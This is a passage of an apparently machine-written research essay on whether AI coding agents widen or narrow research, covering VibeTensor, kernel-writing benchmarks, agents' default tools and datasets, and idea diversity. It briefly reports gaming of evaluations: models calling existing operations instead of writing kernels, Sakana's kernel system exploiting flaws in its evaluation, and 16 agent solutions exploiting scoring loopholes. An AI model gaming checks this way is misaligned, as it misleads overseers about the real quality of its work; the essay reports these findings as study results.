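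This bears on the ratio *r* that Sun and colleagues used to distinguish tools that widen research from tools that narrow it. GPT-5.4 performs almost as well in an unfamiliar programming language, so it helps with unusual projects about as much as with ordinary ones. Kimi K2.5 is useful mainly where a lot of code already exists. A laboratory that can afford only the weaker agent may therefore stay closer to popular languages. But set problems are a narrow test. A scientist who works in a rare language must also do without good libraries for statistics and plotting, or get an agent to write them.

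### A deep-learning library in two months

None of the MirrorCode programs is the kind of library most AI research depends on. In January 2026, a team at NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, released one that agents had written. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the library as storing data on the GPU, running and training networks there, and managing the GPU's memory. PyTorch does this job for most researchers.

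The project took about two months. People set the goals and priorities, but they didn't review the individual changes or run the tests. The agents repeatedly took a limited goal, wrote and compiled the code, ran a few targeted tests, and then ran broader tests to see whether it worked with the rest of the code. They also reviewed one another's code. For many parts, they used differential testing, running the new program and a trusted one (usually PyTorch) on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

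The result has about 202,000 lines in 940 files, excluding outside code. The core accounts for 64,000 of these lines, a separate collection of AI-written kernels for 56,000, and tests for 54,000, which is more than a quarter of the total.

Some of the faults the agents found explain why there are so many tests. One part of the library gave correct answers whenever they tried it alone, but a training run that used it went wrong after many steps. The library was reusing GPU memory without clearing it, so old numbers leaked into new calculations. The agents fixed the fault and added a test that runs training for many steps.

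VibeTensor can train small networks. On three tasks (reversing sequences, classifying small images, and imitating Shakespeare), its learning curves had the same general shape as PyTorch's, but every run was slower. The last column below shows how many experiments fit in a fixed amount of GPU time, relative to PyTorch (one divided by the slowdown).

| Training run | GPU | Slowdown | Experiments for the same GPU time |
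|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sequences | H100 | 3.04× | 33% |
| Reversing sequences | Blackwell | 1.72× | 58% |
| Classifying images | H100 | 5.76× | 17% |
| Classifying images | Blackwell | 6.15× | 16% |
| Imitating Shakespeare | H100 | 5.79× | 17% |
| Imitating Shakespeare | Blackwell | 4.01× | 25% |

On an NVIDIA H100 chip, the 5,000-step Shakespeare run took about 70 seconds in PyTorch and nearly seven minutes in VibeTensor. A group with enough GPU time for 100 such runs in PyTorch could do about 17 in VibeTensor.

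In the invented example of the last section, slower running (*D*) cost a fixed ten researcher-days. The VibeTensor figures show why a fixed number is too simple. If a project needs *G* hours of GPU time on the inherited tool, and the new tool is *s* times slower, the extra GPU time is

(s − 1) × G

With s = 5.8, a small trial that needs 10 GPU-hours in PyTorch takes an extra 48. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $144, less than the price of rebuilding gotree. A full study of 1,000 GPU-hours takes an extra 4,800, or $14,400. Unlike the one-off expense of building the tool, this expense recurs with every experiment. An untuned bespoke tool may therefore be good enough to test whether an idea has promise but too expensive for the large experiments that would convince other people.

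### Fast parts in a slow whole

The VibeTensor library ended up several times slower than PyTorch, but the cause was not its individual kernels, which performed well overall. On the H100, the AI-written kernel for RMSNorm, a common operation, ran 6.3 times faster than PyTorch's version. The kernel for the attention calculation in language models ran 1.54 times faster on a typical training job, but reached only 0.67 of the usual speed on a job with small batches of text.

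Xu and colleagues call part of the answer the "Frankenstein" effect: parts that are each sensible can make a poor whole. Their main example goes like this:

1. Backpropagation works out each update to a network in a backward pass through its layers.
2. Two backward passes at the same time can get in each other's way, or even leave the program waiting forever. The agents prevented this by allowing only one at a time in the whole program.
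3. Passes that have nothing to do with each other must then also take turns.
4. The CPU, which sends the GPU its work, spends time waiting and sends that work late.
5. The fast kernels finish what they have, and the GPU sits partly idle until more arrives.

The rule in the second step is safe and easy to test, and a programmer who reviewed only that code might well approve it. Its effect on speed appears only when the whole library runs. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to such queues and to VibeTensor being an untuned prototype, but don't say how much each contributes.

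Speed was never the project's aim, and its tests mostly checked whether answers were right, so it doesn't show that agents can't write fast libraries. A team that demanded fast training from the start would probably get a better result. But it would have to pay for the tuning itself, while PyTorch's developers have spread their tuning costs over a vast number of users.

### Copies of existing designs

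VibeTensor is a new program, but its design follows PyTorch's. Its commands are modelled on PyTorch's, it executes them one at a time as PyTorch does, and one of its tests checks that a list of PyTorch command names also exists in VibeTensor. It runs only on NVIDIA chips. It is slower than PyTorch and favours much the same research ideas.

There were good reasons to use a familiar design. It made it possible to compare the two programs' answers, and it lets researchers use the library without learning a new design. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the language Rust also had an existing program to follow, as did every task in MirrorCode. These cases show that reproducing a known design has become cheap, but they are much weaker evidence about the cost of creating a new one.

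One advantage of a private library is that a researcher with an unconventional idea can change anything in it, including how it stores numbers or calculates a backward pass. PyTorch has so many users that its developers can't redesign its core for one researcher's experiment. VibeTensor also accepts new operations as separate plug-ins. Capsule networks, though, lacked the lower-level kernels that make an operation fast on a particular chip.

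### AI-written kernels on NVIDIA chips

Agents now write correct kernels for many operations in less than the hour that Barham and Isard gave their compiler in 2019. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave agents half an hour to replace each of 210 existing operations. PyTorch supplied 110 of these, vLLM, which runs language models efficiently, supplied 50, and cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, supplied the other 50. The agents wrote in Triton, a kernel language whose compilers can translate the same code for different chips. A kernel counted as correct only if it gave the right answer for every tested combination of data shapes, number formats and memory layouts.

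Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of the kernels right in one attempt without feedback, and 87% when it worked as an agent that could test and correct its code. The agent solved 92% of the PyTorch operations and 94% of those from cuBLAS, but only 68% of the more specialised ones from vLLM.

The correct kernels that replaced cuBLAS routines ran at about half the speed of the originals, which NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years. On vLLM's operations, the agent roughly matched the existing code, and AKO4all, an agent built specially for kernels, was 1.62 times faster on the ones it got right. Zang and colleagues measured speed only on the kernels each agent got right, so the speeds are a poor guide to which agent is best. They also ran most agents only once.

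The pattern is encouraging for off-path ideas. Agents are least likely to beat human engineers on matrix multiplication, where those engineers have worked hardest. An unusual operation has no tuned version, so even a mediocre kernel could be a large improvement over the wasteful copying that capsule networks needed. But agents succeed less often on specialised operations, and they could do worse still on an off-path operation, which may be more unusual than anything in vLLM.

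A working kernel is also cheap, at around $7, which is less than a human specialist would charge for a few minutes of work. The specialised agents used an average of 4.99 million tokens for each correct kernel, and the whole study cost about $20,000 for over 15 billion tokens, or about $1.33 per million. The $7 figure is rough because the models in the study have different prices.

Cheap AI-written kernels still need to be checked. Some of the models that answered without feedback called the existing operation instead of writing a new one. Zang and colleagues' defences caught 13 such answers when a model had one attempt at each kernel and 30 when it had five. *KForge* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which analysts found that a much-publicised kernel-writing system from Sakana AI had exploited flaws in its own evaluation.

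### Less common chips

Zang and colleagues also tested the 110 PyTorch operations on six kinds of hardware. One was NVIDIA's, three were from the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two were from makers they do not name. AutoKernel, an agent built for this kind of work, got 87% right on NVIDIA and 25% on Iluvatar CoreX, although the operations and programming language were the same.

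Part of that fall may come from gaps in the agent's knowledge and part from the chip's own software, since a compiler with few users tends to have more faults and missing features. The two causes look alike to a researcher with a deadline, but different people can fix them. A better agent may have fewer gaps in its knowledge of a rare chip, but it would still have to work around a broken compiler until somebody fixed it.

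*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found the same weakness on other hardware. It gave seven models 285 tasks on chips from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google, and reported that they did poorly on platforms that were rare in their training data. According to *JAXBench* (2026), the best of them wrote a correct kernel for Google's chips on the first attempt in only 8.4–10.5% of cases. Even on NVIDIA's chips, DeepSeek-V3 got none of the convolutions right. But the models are more than a year old and could not test and revise their code as an agent can, so these results are weak evidence of what is possible now.

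Correct code can also leave a chip's main strengths unused. *CANN Bench* (2026) cites a test of 102 kernels for AMD's neural processors, which are separate from its GPUs. Modern chips save time by applying one instruction to many numbers at once, and the models' kernels averaged only about 10% for how well they did this.

The usual explanation is a shortage of examples. Programmers have published many kernels for NVIDIA's chips, along with manuals and advice on speeding them up. *AscendCraft* (2026) points out that far fewer kernels are public for neural processors such as Huawei's. The research-tool lottery therefore affects the agents too, because they learned most about the hardware that earlier researchers chose, which makes that hardware the easiest choice for the next researcher.

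But people can work on the lack of examples. Wen and colleagues found that models did better on unfamiliar platforms if the prompt included one good kernel of the same type. EvoKernel, which lets an agent reuse what it learned from earlier attempts, raised the share of correct kernels for Huawei's chips from 11% to 83% in its developers' own version of a standard test. That result, which *CANN Bench* also cites, covers correctness, not speed. It suggests that the agent was limited more by a lack of experience than by a lack of ability.

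AMD has tried to produce large numbers of the examples that agents lack. Its researchers had agents turn ordinary PyTorch code into kernels for AMD's GPUs, run them on the chips, and keep those that worked. The collection in *AMDKernelVault* (2026) includes 62,153 checked kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA. A small model trained on the collection got 34% of a set of HIP kernels right at the first attempt, more than any other model in the comparison, though its kernels weren't always the fastest. Agents can thus help to make their own training examples, but somebody still has to own the chips and pay for the work. AMD has a commercial reason to do so, but the inventor of an experimental chip may not have the money, even with the same reason.

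### Moving existing code from NVIDIA to AMD

Converting an existing CUDA program for AMD's GPUs is often easier than writing a new kernel for them, and may not need an agent. AMD designed its programming interface, HIP, so that its commands closely mirror CUDA's. A tool called hipify can translate the code automatically each time it is compiled, so programmers only have to maintain the CUDA version, as *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) explains. The developers of Octopus, a program that simulates the behaviour of electrons, needed only a set of simple substitutions to support most of HIP, according to *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026). They made the change because computing centres, including one of the Max Planck Society's, had bought AMD chips.

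A translation that works can still be slow. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026) describes the conversion of Awkward Array, a library that particle physicists use for data of irregular shape. After a direct translation, a kernel tuned for NVIDIA could run 5 to 10 times slower on an AMD chip, because the two chips are built differently. The developers made the AMD kernels as fast as the originals with a few techniques that other projects can reuse, such as splitting up kernels that ran faster on NVIDIA as one piece and fetching data from memory in larger blocks. Agents are well suited to repeatedly measuring and changing code, although finding the general rules that make this work quick took expertise.

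These conversions give researchers a second chip supplier but do little to widen their choice of ideas. AMD made its chips easy to adopt by imitating what programmers already knew, so closely that PyTorch still calls an AMD GPU "cuda", as *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) notes. Ideas that run well on NVIDIA's chips now run well on AMD's too, but the conversions don't help researchers pursue ideas that suit neither.

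### What code cannot change

Even good software can only use the operations its chip performs. Wen and colleagues describe what the three main chip designs do best, and all three prioritize multiplying matrices. Google's chip directly connects thousands of small units for multiplying and adding in a large grid, so it can multiply matrices without going back to memory for every intermediate result. It is less suited to programs that often branch (do one thing or another depending on the data) or that treat each number separately. Huawei's chip has separate units for control, for lists of numbers and for matrices. NVIDIA's GPUs are more flexible, but they also have special units for multiplying matrices.

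A simplified calculation shows what this means for an idea that relies on something else. Let *W_m* be the amount of matrix multiplication in an experiment and *W_o* the amount of all other computation, and let *R_m* and *R_o* be the highest speeds at which the chip can do them. If it does one after the other, the experiment takes at least

t = W_m / R_m + W_o / R_o

Suppose a chip can do 100 units of matrix multiplication a second but only 5 units of any other work (these numbers are invented). If it does one kind of work at a time, an experiment with 95 units of matrix multiplication and 5 of other work takes at least 1.95 seconds. An experiment with 50 units of each takes at least 10.5 seconds, more than five times as long for the same total amount of work. If the chip can do both kinds at once, as Huawei's can, the minimum time is that of whichever kind takes longer. The minimums are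 then 1 second and 10 seconds, so the second experiment takes ten times as long.

A perfect kernel reaches this limit but can't beat it. An agent could get below it only by changing the computation, for example by expressing more of the idea as matrix multiplication. That is sometimes a real improvement, but at other times it means altering the idea to suit the chip, which is how the lottery works.

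Capsule networks were probably held back by both missing kernels and GPUs that didn't suit them. An agent might now write those kernels for a few dollars, but a chip designed for capsules is still slow and expensive to develop.

Cheap code may still affect which chips companies build, because it could end the deadlock over unusual chips that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg described. If agents could write the software within weeks of a chip's release, its maker would no longer have to wait for thousands of programmers to take an interest. EvoKernel's results on Huawei's chips suggest that this is possible, but AutoKernel's 25% on Iluvatar CoreX shows that it isn't yet automatic.

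## Which tools, datasets and methods do AI agents choose when free to choose?

The arithmetic of off-path costs assumes that somebody has already thought of the off-path idea and is weighing it against a supported one. An automated researcher also has to come up with the idea, and cheap tools don't help with ideas that it never considers. Let *q* be the chance that a researcher considers a given off-path idea at all. With the same invented distribution as before, the share of good off-path ideas that somebody tries is

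q × e^(−L/50)

Suppose human researchers consider half of all off-path ideas, and trying one takes them 100 extra days. They end up trying about 7% of all off-path ideas. If agents need only 43 extra days but consider one idea in ten, they try about 4%. With these numbers, agents try more off-path ideas than people do only if they consider them at least a third as often. An agent's default, meaning what it picks when nobody tells it what to use, therefore matters a great deal.

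### Libraries and programming languages

Early studies found that models strongly favoured popular tools by default. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now outdated, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 small Python tasks without naming a library, then compared the libraries in the answers with those in reference solutions. The models used NumPy, the usual library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it.

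Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects, such as a high-speed trading platform, for which Python is a poor choice because they need speed or close control of the machine. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language made for this kind of work.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The prompt for the small tasks told the models to use an external library, which may have led them to use libraries they didn't need, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues took as a sign of low diversity, but the reference solutions used just 34, so the tasks may not have called for more.

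When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages or libraries for a project, the rankings were a poor guide to what the same models used in their code. A researcher therefore can't find out an agent's default by asking it which tool is best. Twist and colleagues worry that these defaults could become stronger as new models learn from code that older models wrote. This would be the path dependence of the QWERTY story, with agents joining the users of whichever tool is ahead.

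Newer Anthropic models more often write custom code instead of choosing an existing tool. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares five of the company's models, which were given the same requests, such as "add caching", in its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and June 2026. The requests covered 20 categories of software and named no tools, and the agent started each time from one of four small projects. Claude Fable 5 gave 810 responses, 761 of which contained an identifiable choice. Custom code made up 11% of the choices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.7% for Opus 4.6, 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5.

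The increase was uneven, as the share of custom code in six of the categories shows:

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching (keeping recent results at hand) | 0% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Observability (tracking errors and performance) | 12% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
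| Email | 32% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags (switching features on and off) | 66% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Most of the change comes from the top three rows, and each cell is based on a small number of choices. For example, the 57% for caching is 16 out of 28 choices.

Elsewhere Fable 5 hardly varied. It chose GitHub Actions, which runs tests and releases automatically, in all 55 cases, and Stripe for payments in all 21. An agent can write a simple cache in a few dozen lines, but no code it writes can replace a company's servers or its agreements with banks. Amplifying similarly distinguishes thin layers of code, which the newer models replace, from infrastructure, which they keep.

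Most of the custom code is a modest substitute for a known product. All 16 caches came with a note naming Redis, the standard product, as the replacement if the project grew, and agents named a commercial successor for about a third of all 163 custom builds. In one case the agent wrote its own login system because the service it would have used required an account that only a human could create. Agents may therefore be writing more custom code partly because they can do it without asking anyone. In research, the same obstacle would push agents towards datasets that need no registration or signed licence.

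Amplifying has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells private versions of these measurements to companies that want agents to pick their products. It also studied web software, which is very different from research. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same training cutoff and nearly the same share of custom code, which Amplifying takes as evidence that the change is shared across a generation of models. But both models are Anthropic's, so the comparison can't show whether other companies' models have changed too.

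In 13 of the 20 categories, the agents' most common choice changed with the starting project. Some of this was unavoidable, because a Python program can't simply use a JavaScript library. But the agents still adapted their choices to the tools they inherited, much as researchers do in the research-tool lottery.

### Using a tool and choosing it

Agents can work with unpopular tools too, which makes a habit of picking popular ones a less serious limit. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (March 2026), Willison reports that, contrary to his expectations, coding agents didn't push programmers towards whatever was most common in the training data. He gets excellent results when he tells an agent to read the help text of a tool he has just written. Agents also do well in private codebases that no model saw in training, because they look up existing examples, test what they write and fix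 what fails.

Willison is interested in what happens when a person chooses a tool other than the one an agent recommends. He treats the question of which tools agents recommend as separate, and cites an earlier edition of Amplifying's study on it. His account is one programmer's experience, but it fits GPT-5.4's strong results in programming languages that hardly anyone uses.

A human researcher with an unusual idea may be able to override the agent's default choice with a line in the prompt, but when the researcher is automated, there may be nobody to write that line.

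### Four agents and 447 datasets

In *Athanor* (October 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the job of post-training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Post-training turns a raw model, which merely continues a text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Each agent had eight GPUs, and its only instruction was one sentence telling it to raise the model's score as far as possible on six kinds of test: mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions, and tasks that take many steps.

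Nobody suggested a method to the agents, but they had starter code for the usual training methods, which they could edit or replace. They could train on public datasets, problems they generated, and answers from models they had trained, but they couldn't call any other model for help.

After 104 hours and about $12,000, the agents had raised the score from 15.9 to 67.3. The model maker's own post-trained version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their version scored 48.2 and the maker's scored 47.9. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the agents roughly matched the maker's version.

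The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. Within the first hour, all four agents settled on the same main source, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions that a stronger model had produced. It made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents could read one another's files, so some may have copied this choice. But they wrote no notes for each other until the sixteenth hour, when the operator told them that the result would count for the whole team.

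Zhou and colleagues think the four agents made the same choice out of shared habit, because they are copies of one model with the same prior knowledge. The agents may also simply have chosen well. At hour 36, one of them noted that all the team's models depended on that one collection, and trained a new model from scratch on other data. It scored about 55, when the team's best was about 62. Averaging the new model with the main one lowered the logic score, and the agent dropped it. A second alternative, trained on shorter examples, also did worse.

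These trials are weak evidence that the favourite was better. The alternatives got one round of experiments each, while four agents had already spent a day and a half improving models trained on the favourite. The first model that the same agent had trained on the favourite scored only 49.7, and it reached 57.3 after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. No agent trained two models in the same way on different data, so nobody knows whether AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled is the best of the 447. Ideas outside the mainstream are often judged this way, with a first attempt compared to a rival that many people have already improved.

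Trying everything would not have been practical either. The agents' first full training runs took at least 4.4 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, one run on each of the 447 datasets would take almost 16,000 GPU-hours, about five times what the whole project used. Any researcher, human or AI, has to rely on experience to decide what to try.

The team's best score reached 60 within a day, and the other three days added about seven points. In the last two days, the winning model's ancestors received no new training data, and the gains came from averaging the team's models and training them on their own best answers. Zhou and colleagues consider the small range of ideas the clearest limit on the result. Model size was probably not the limit, since the maker's reasoning version of the model, which is the same size, scored 80.5. However, the maker built its small models with help from much larger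 ones that the agents could not use.

### One template in more than 20 runs

Agents converge on methods as well as data. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. It left in place the datasets, the scoring programs and the baselines the paper had tried to beat. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to devise its own method.

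One of the tasks was continual learning, in which a model learns new things one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. In more than 20 runs, every method the agents devised trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and penalised changes to weights that had mattered before. The methods, which had names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, differed mainly in how they measured which weights mattered. On a task about matching images with text, every method relied on making the model's predictions more confident.

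Garikaparthi and colleagues say the agents often took their approach from the baseline code they were given. The instructions strongly encouraged them to search the literature for other ideas, but they rarely did. This is close to the simplest form of the research-tool lottery, because the code that happened to be available shaped the idea. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same problem with different baseline code and checking whether their methods change.

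The human authors sometimes stayed close to the template too, so to some extent the agents were reproducing the conventions of the field. The method that Garikaparthi and colleagues removed from the continual-learning paper also trains a small set of added weights. The one they removed from a paper on explaining predictions is a variant of integrated gradients, as were four of the agents' five attempts.

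It is also unclear how much convergence matters when runs are cheap. Suppose each run has an independent chance *p* of leaving the template. The chance that none of 20 runs does so is

(1 − p)^20

If each independent run has a probability p of departing from the usual choice, the chance that 20 runs all make that choice is (1 − p)^20. This is still 5% when p is 0.14, so 20 identical results can't rule out that about one run in seven would try something else. Even if p were only 1%, 100 runs would have a 63% chance of including at least one departure. A laboratory could then get variety by repetition, provided that the runs are independent and somebody recognises the unusual result as worth pursuing. If all the agents overlook the same option, further runs won't find it.

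### New code for familiar ideas

In *Beyond Final Scores*, published in August 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues tried to count how often agents come up with something new. They gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 36 long tasks such as speeding up a program, improving a model or writing code for a GPU. Each model attempted each task three times, and they kept its best solution, for 252 solutions in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight types, and people then checked every solution it had labelled novel.

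Only three solutions passed. In 111 cases, the agent had stacked several established techniques on a standard approach, and in 16 it had exploited a loophole in the scoring. One of the three novel solutions came from Kimi K2.7 Code, which had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the parts accordingly, and corrected the remaining errors. Each step is familiar, but the combination was unusual for this task.

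The true number may be somewhat higher, since people checked only the solutions that the sorting model had flagged. Li and colleagues also did not count how often human engineers produce something novel on such tasks. Anyone with a few hours to raise a score would probably start by combining known techniques. The tasks gave no credit for originality itself, so they may also understate what the models could do in freer conditions.

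All 252 solutions involved new code, but almost none involved a new approach. Fable 5's caches are custom code for a standard purpose, and VibeTensor is a new library that follows PyTorch's design. Researchers did the reverse with capsule networks, building an unusual idea from standard library operations.

New code within a familiar approach can still be valuable. One of Athanor's agents found that its model kept looping, repeating the same text until it ran out of space. This happened when the model always picked the most likely next word, as it did in five of the six tests. The standard training method couldn't fix this because it used randomly varied answers, which seldom loop. The agent rewrote the training program so that the model produced a quarter of its practice answers without random variation, as in those five tests. Loops on its validation problems fell from 86 to 18, and the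 other three agents soon copied the change.

A researcher who depended on somebody else's training program might have had to live with that fault. Building tools cheaply therefore frees agents from the details of inherited software. But the lottery is about which ideas researchers pursue, and the evidence for greater freedom in that choice is much weaker.

### How agents' ideas compare with people's

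These results don't show that agents are narrower than human researchers, who also have habits. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) made that comparison using 219,655 AI-generated research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. The ideas came from five models and five agent frameworks, which are different ways of organising a model's work. Each run began with five related papers, and in four of the frameworks the agent could search for more.

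To measure variety, Tang and Yang used a model that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The breadth of *n* ideas with vectors *eᵢ* is their average distance from one another:

breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way. They also measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers. For people, they used the starting papers to measure breadth, and later papers that cited at least one of them to measure distance.

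| Source of the ideas | Breadth within an area | Distance from the starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| AI, all frameworks | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| One answer, no literature search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |

The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers and stayed about 21% closer to where they started. The difference in spread is modest but appeared in every one of the 12 scientific fields except mathematics, while the difference in distance appeared in all 12.

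The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the agents. They were told to build on five particular papers, whereas a human paper counted as a follow-on if it cited just one of the five, perhaps in passing. The human researchers also drew on years of other reading. The one frontier model, GPT-5.4, did no better than the other four, which were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. It had the lowest breadth of all, at 0.518, and its ideas were closer than average to the starting papers.

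GPT-5.4, however, was the only model whose ideas did as well as human follow-on work on estimated impact. Tang and Yang estimated impact from how often researchers had cited the 20 human papers most similar to each idea, a crude measure that only weakly predicts a human paper's own citations. Even so, as with the agents in Athanor, a narrow choice may also be a sensible one, because a model that has learned which directions tend to succeed will propose them more often.

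Tang and Yang also separated each idea into a question and a method. The agent proposed a method absent from the five starting papers in 90.4% of cases, but it asked a new question in only 10.5%. The 90.4% figure overstates originality, because any well-known technique that those five papers hadn't used counted as new. The low rate of new questions matters more for the lottery, because new questions often lack a dataset and a benchmark, which makes them the ideas that inherited tools support least.

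### Attempts to widen the choice

The simplest remedy is to ask for originality. All five frameworks did so, and Agent Laboratory used the strongest wording, requiring ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the farthest of the five from the starting papers, but also the most alike, as the table shows. The agents seem to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction. Literature search also had a limited benefit. Every framework with search got farther from the starting papers than the one without it, but none got as far as people did.

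Mixing models makes ideas slightly more varied. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from two different models were on average 0.570 apart, which closes about a third of the gap between the agents' 0.554 and the human 0.599. Mixing related models probably adds less variety, since Amplifying found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code and 80% of the time on the exact tool. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models might converge less than their four identical agents did, but they haven't tested this.

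Another approach is to change how agents work together. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, 50 times for each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different ideas a collection contains. It is calculated from a matrix of the similarities between every pair of proposals, divided by the number of proposals. If *λᵢ* are that matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1, the score is

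exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A collection of identical proposals scores 1, and *n* completely different ones score *n*.

Groups whose agents all played early-career researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different disciplines scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Agents in senior roles produced more variety than juniors when Chen and colleagues let them talk as equals, so seniority alone does not explain the experts' lower variety. The researchers attribute it to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

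Adding more agents increased variety only slightly. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of agents from three to seven, the variety score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 and 3.3, so more than doubling the number of agents added only about 6% more variety. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see whether the more varied ones were any good.

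A person can also choose the direction for an agent. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by telling agents the main idea of a method the researchers had removed, without giving them any code. On a materials science text-processing task, the agent reached 83% of the original method's score with this hint, up from 49% in its best attempt without it. On a continual-learning task, the hint did not improve on the best earlier run. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan followed the idea faithfully, but its code for generating training data never produced any, and the agent reached only 2% of the original score.

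Even with the winning idea, those agents mostly failed because they couldn't build it well enough. GPT-5 is now an old model, and MirrorCode suggests that building has since become much easier. Assigned directions might work better today, so this experiment would be worth repeating.

Li and colleagues tried a gentler kind of direction. They had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and scores its answers. One of the new rules made the agent stop after every five saved changes, check whether it was stuck, and if so try a larger change to the structure of its solution. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Rewriting a program in C is a larger step than adjusting it, but it is not an unusual idea. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the harness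 and by 0.06 on similar ones, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Other rules changed at the same time, so this rule may not account for all of the improvement.

None of these studies tried giving each agent a different main dataset at the start, which may be the easiest remedy for a team like Athanor's. Athanor's four agents each trained their own first model anyway, so using different datasets would have taken almost no extra work. If they had also used the same training settings, the team would have had a fair comparison of four datasets within the first day.

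## Can datasets be made to order as software can?

Athanor's agents were free to write their own training problems, but all four took most of their public data from the same existing collection. How well their own data could have replaced it depends on what makes an item in a dataset correct. In a rule-checked dataset, such as puzzles or coding tasks with tests, a program can check whether an answer is right. In a judged dataset, correctness is a matter of opinion, such as whether a reply flatters the user or which of two answers is better. A measured dataset records something that happened, such as how long people spent on a task or whether a molecule bound to a protein.

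A dataset of *n* items costs roughly

F + n·c + k·v

where *F* is the cost of designing it, *c* is the cost of producing one item, and *v* is the cost of a person's check on one of the *k* items that people look at. Design consists mostly of writing and programming, so agents reduce F for every kind of dataset. How much they reduce the other costs varies a great deal.

### Puzzles and coding tasks

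For rule-checked data, c can fall almost to zero, because an agent can write a program that produces the items. In *ReSyn*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave a language model about 100 keywords and had it write eight such programs for each one. Every program creates random problems at a chosen difficulty, turns them into questions in English, and checks the answers. In one example, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path with the lowest total from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The program works out that path itself, square by square, so nobody has to supply an answer key.

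Only 418 of the roughly 800 programs passed filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the programs, also reviewed the code and the questions, and a statistical test removed programs whose difficulty setting didn't make the problems harder. He and colleagues used the remaining programs to produce 16,000 training puzzles and could have produced far more. Training on these puzzles raised a small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.3 to 91.4, although the researchers had supplied no real mathematics data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so more of a current agent's programs would probably pass.

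AI developers already generate data this way on a large scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model of that name, describes how agents built thousands of command-line training tasks. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that produces about 35,000 candidate tasks a day for agents that operate desktop software. In that system 94.5% of the checkers ran, but a checker can run and still give wrong verdicts. *RLVE* (2025) used hand-built training problems to avoid this risk, which is serious because one faulty checker can spoil every item that depends on it.

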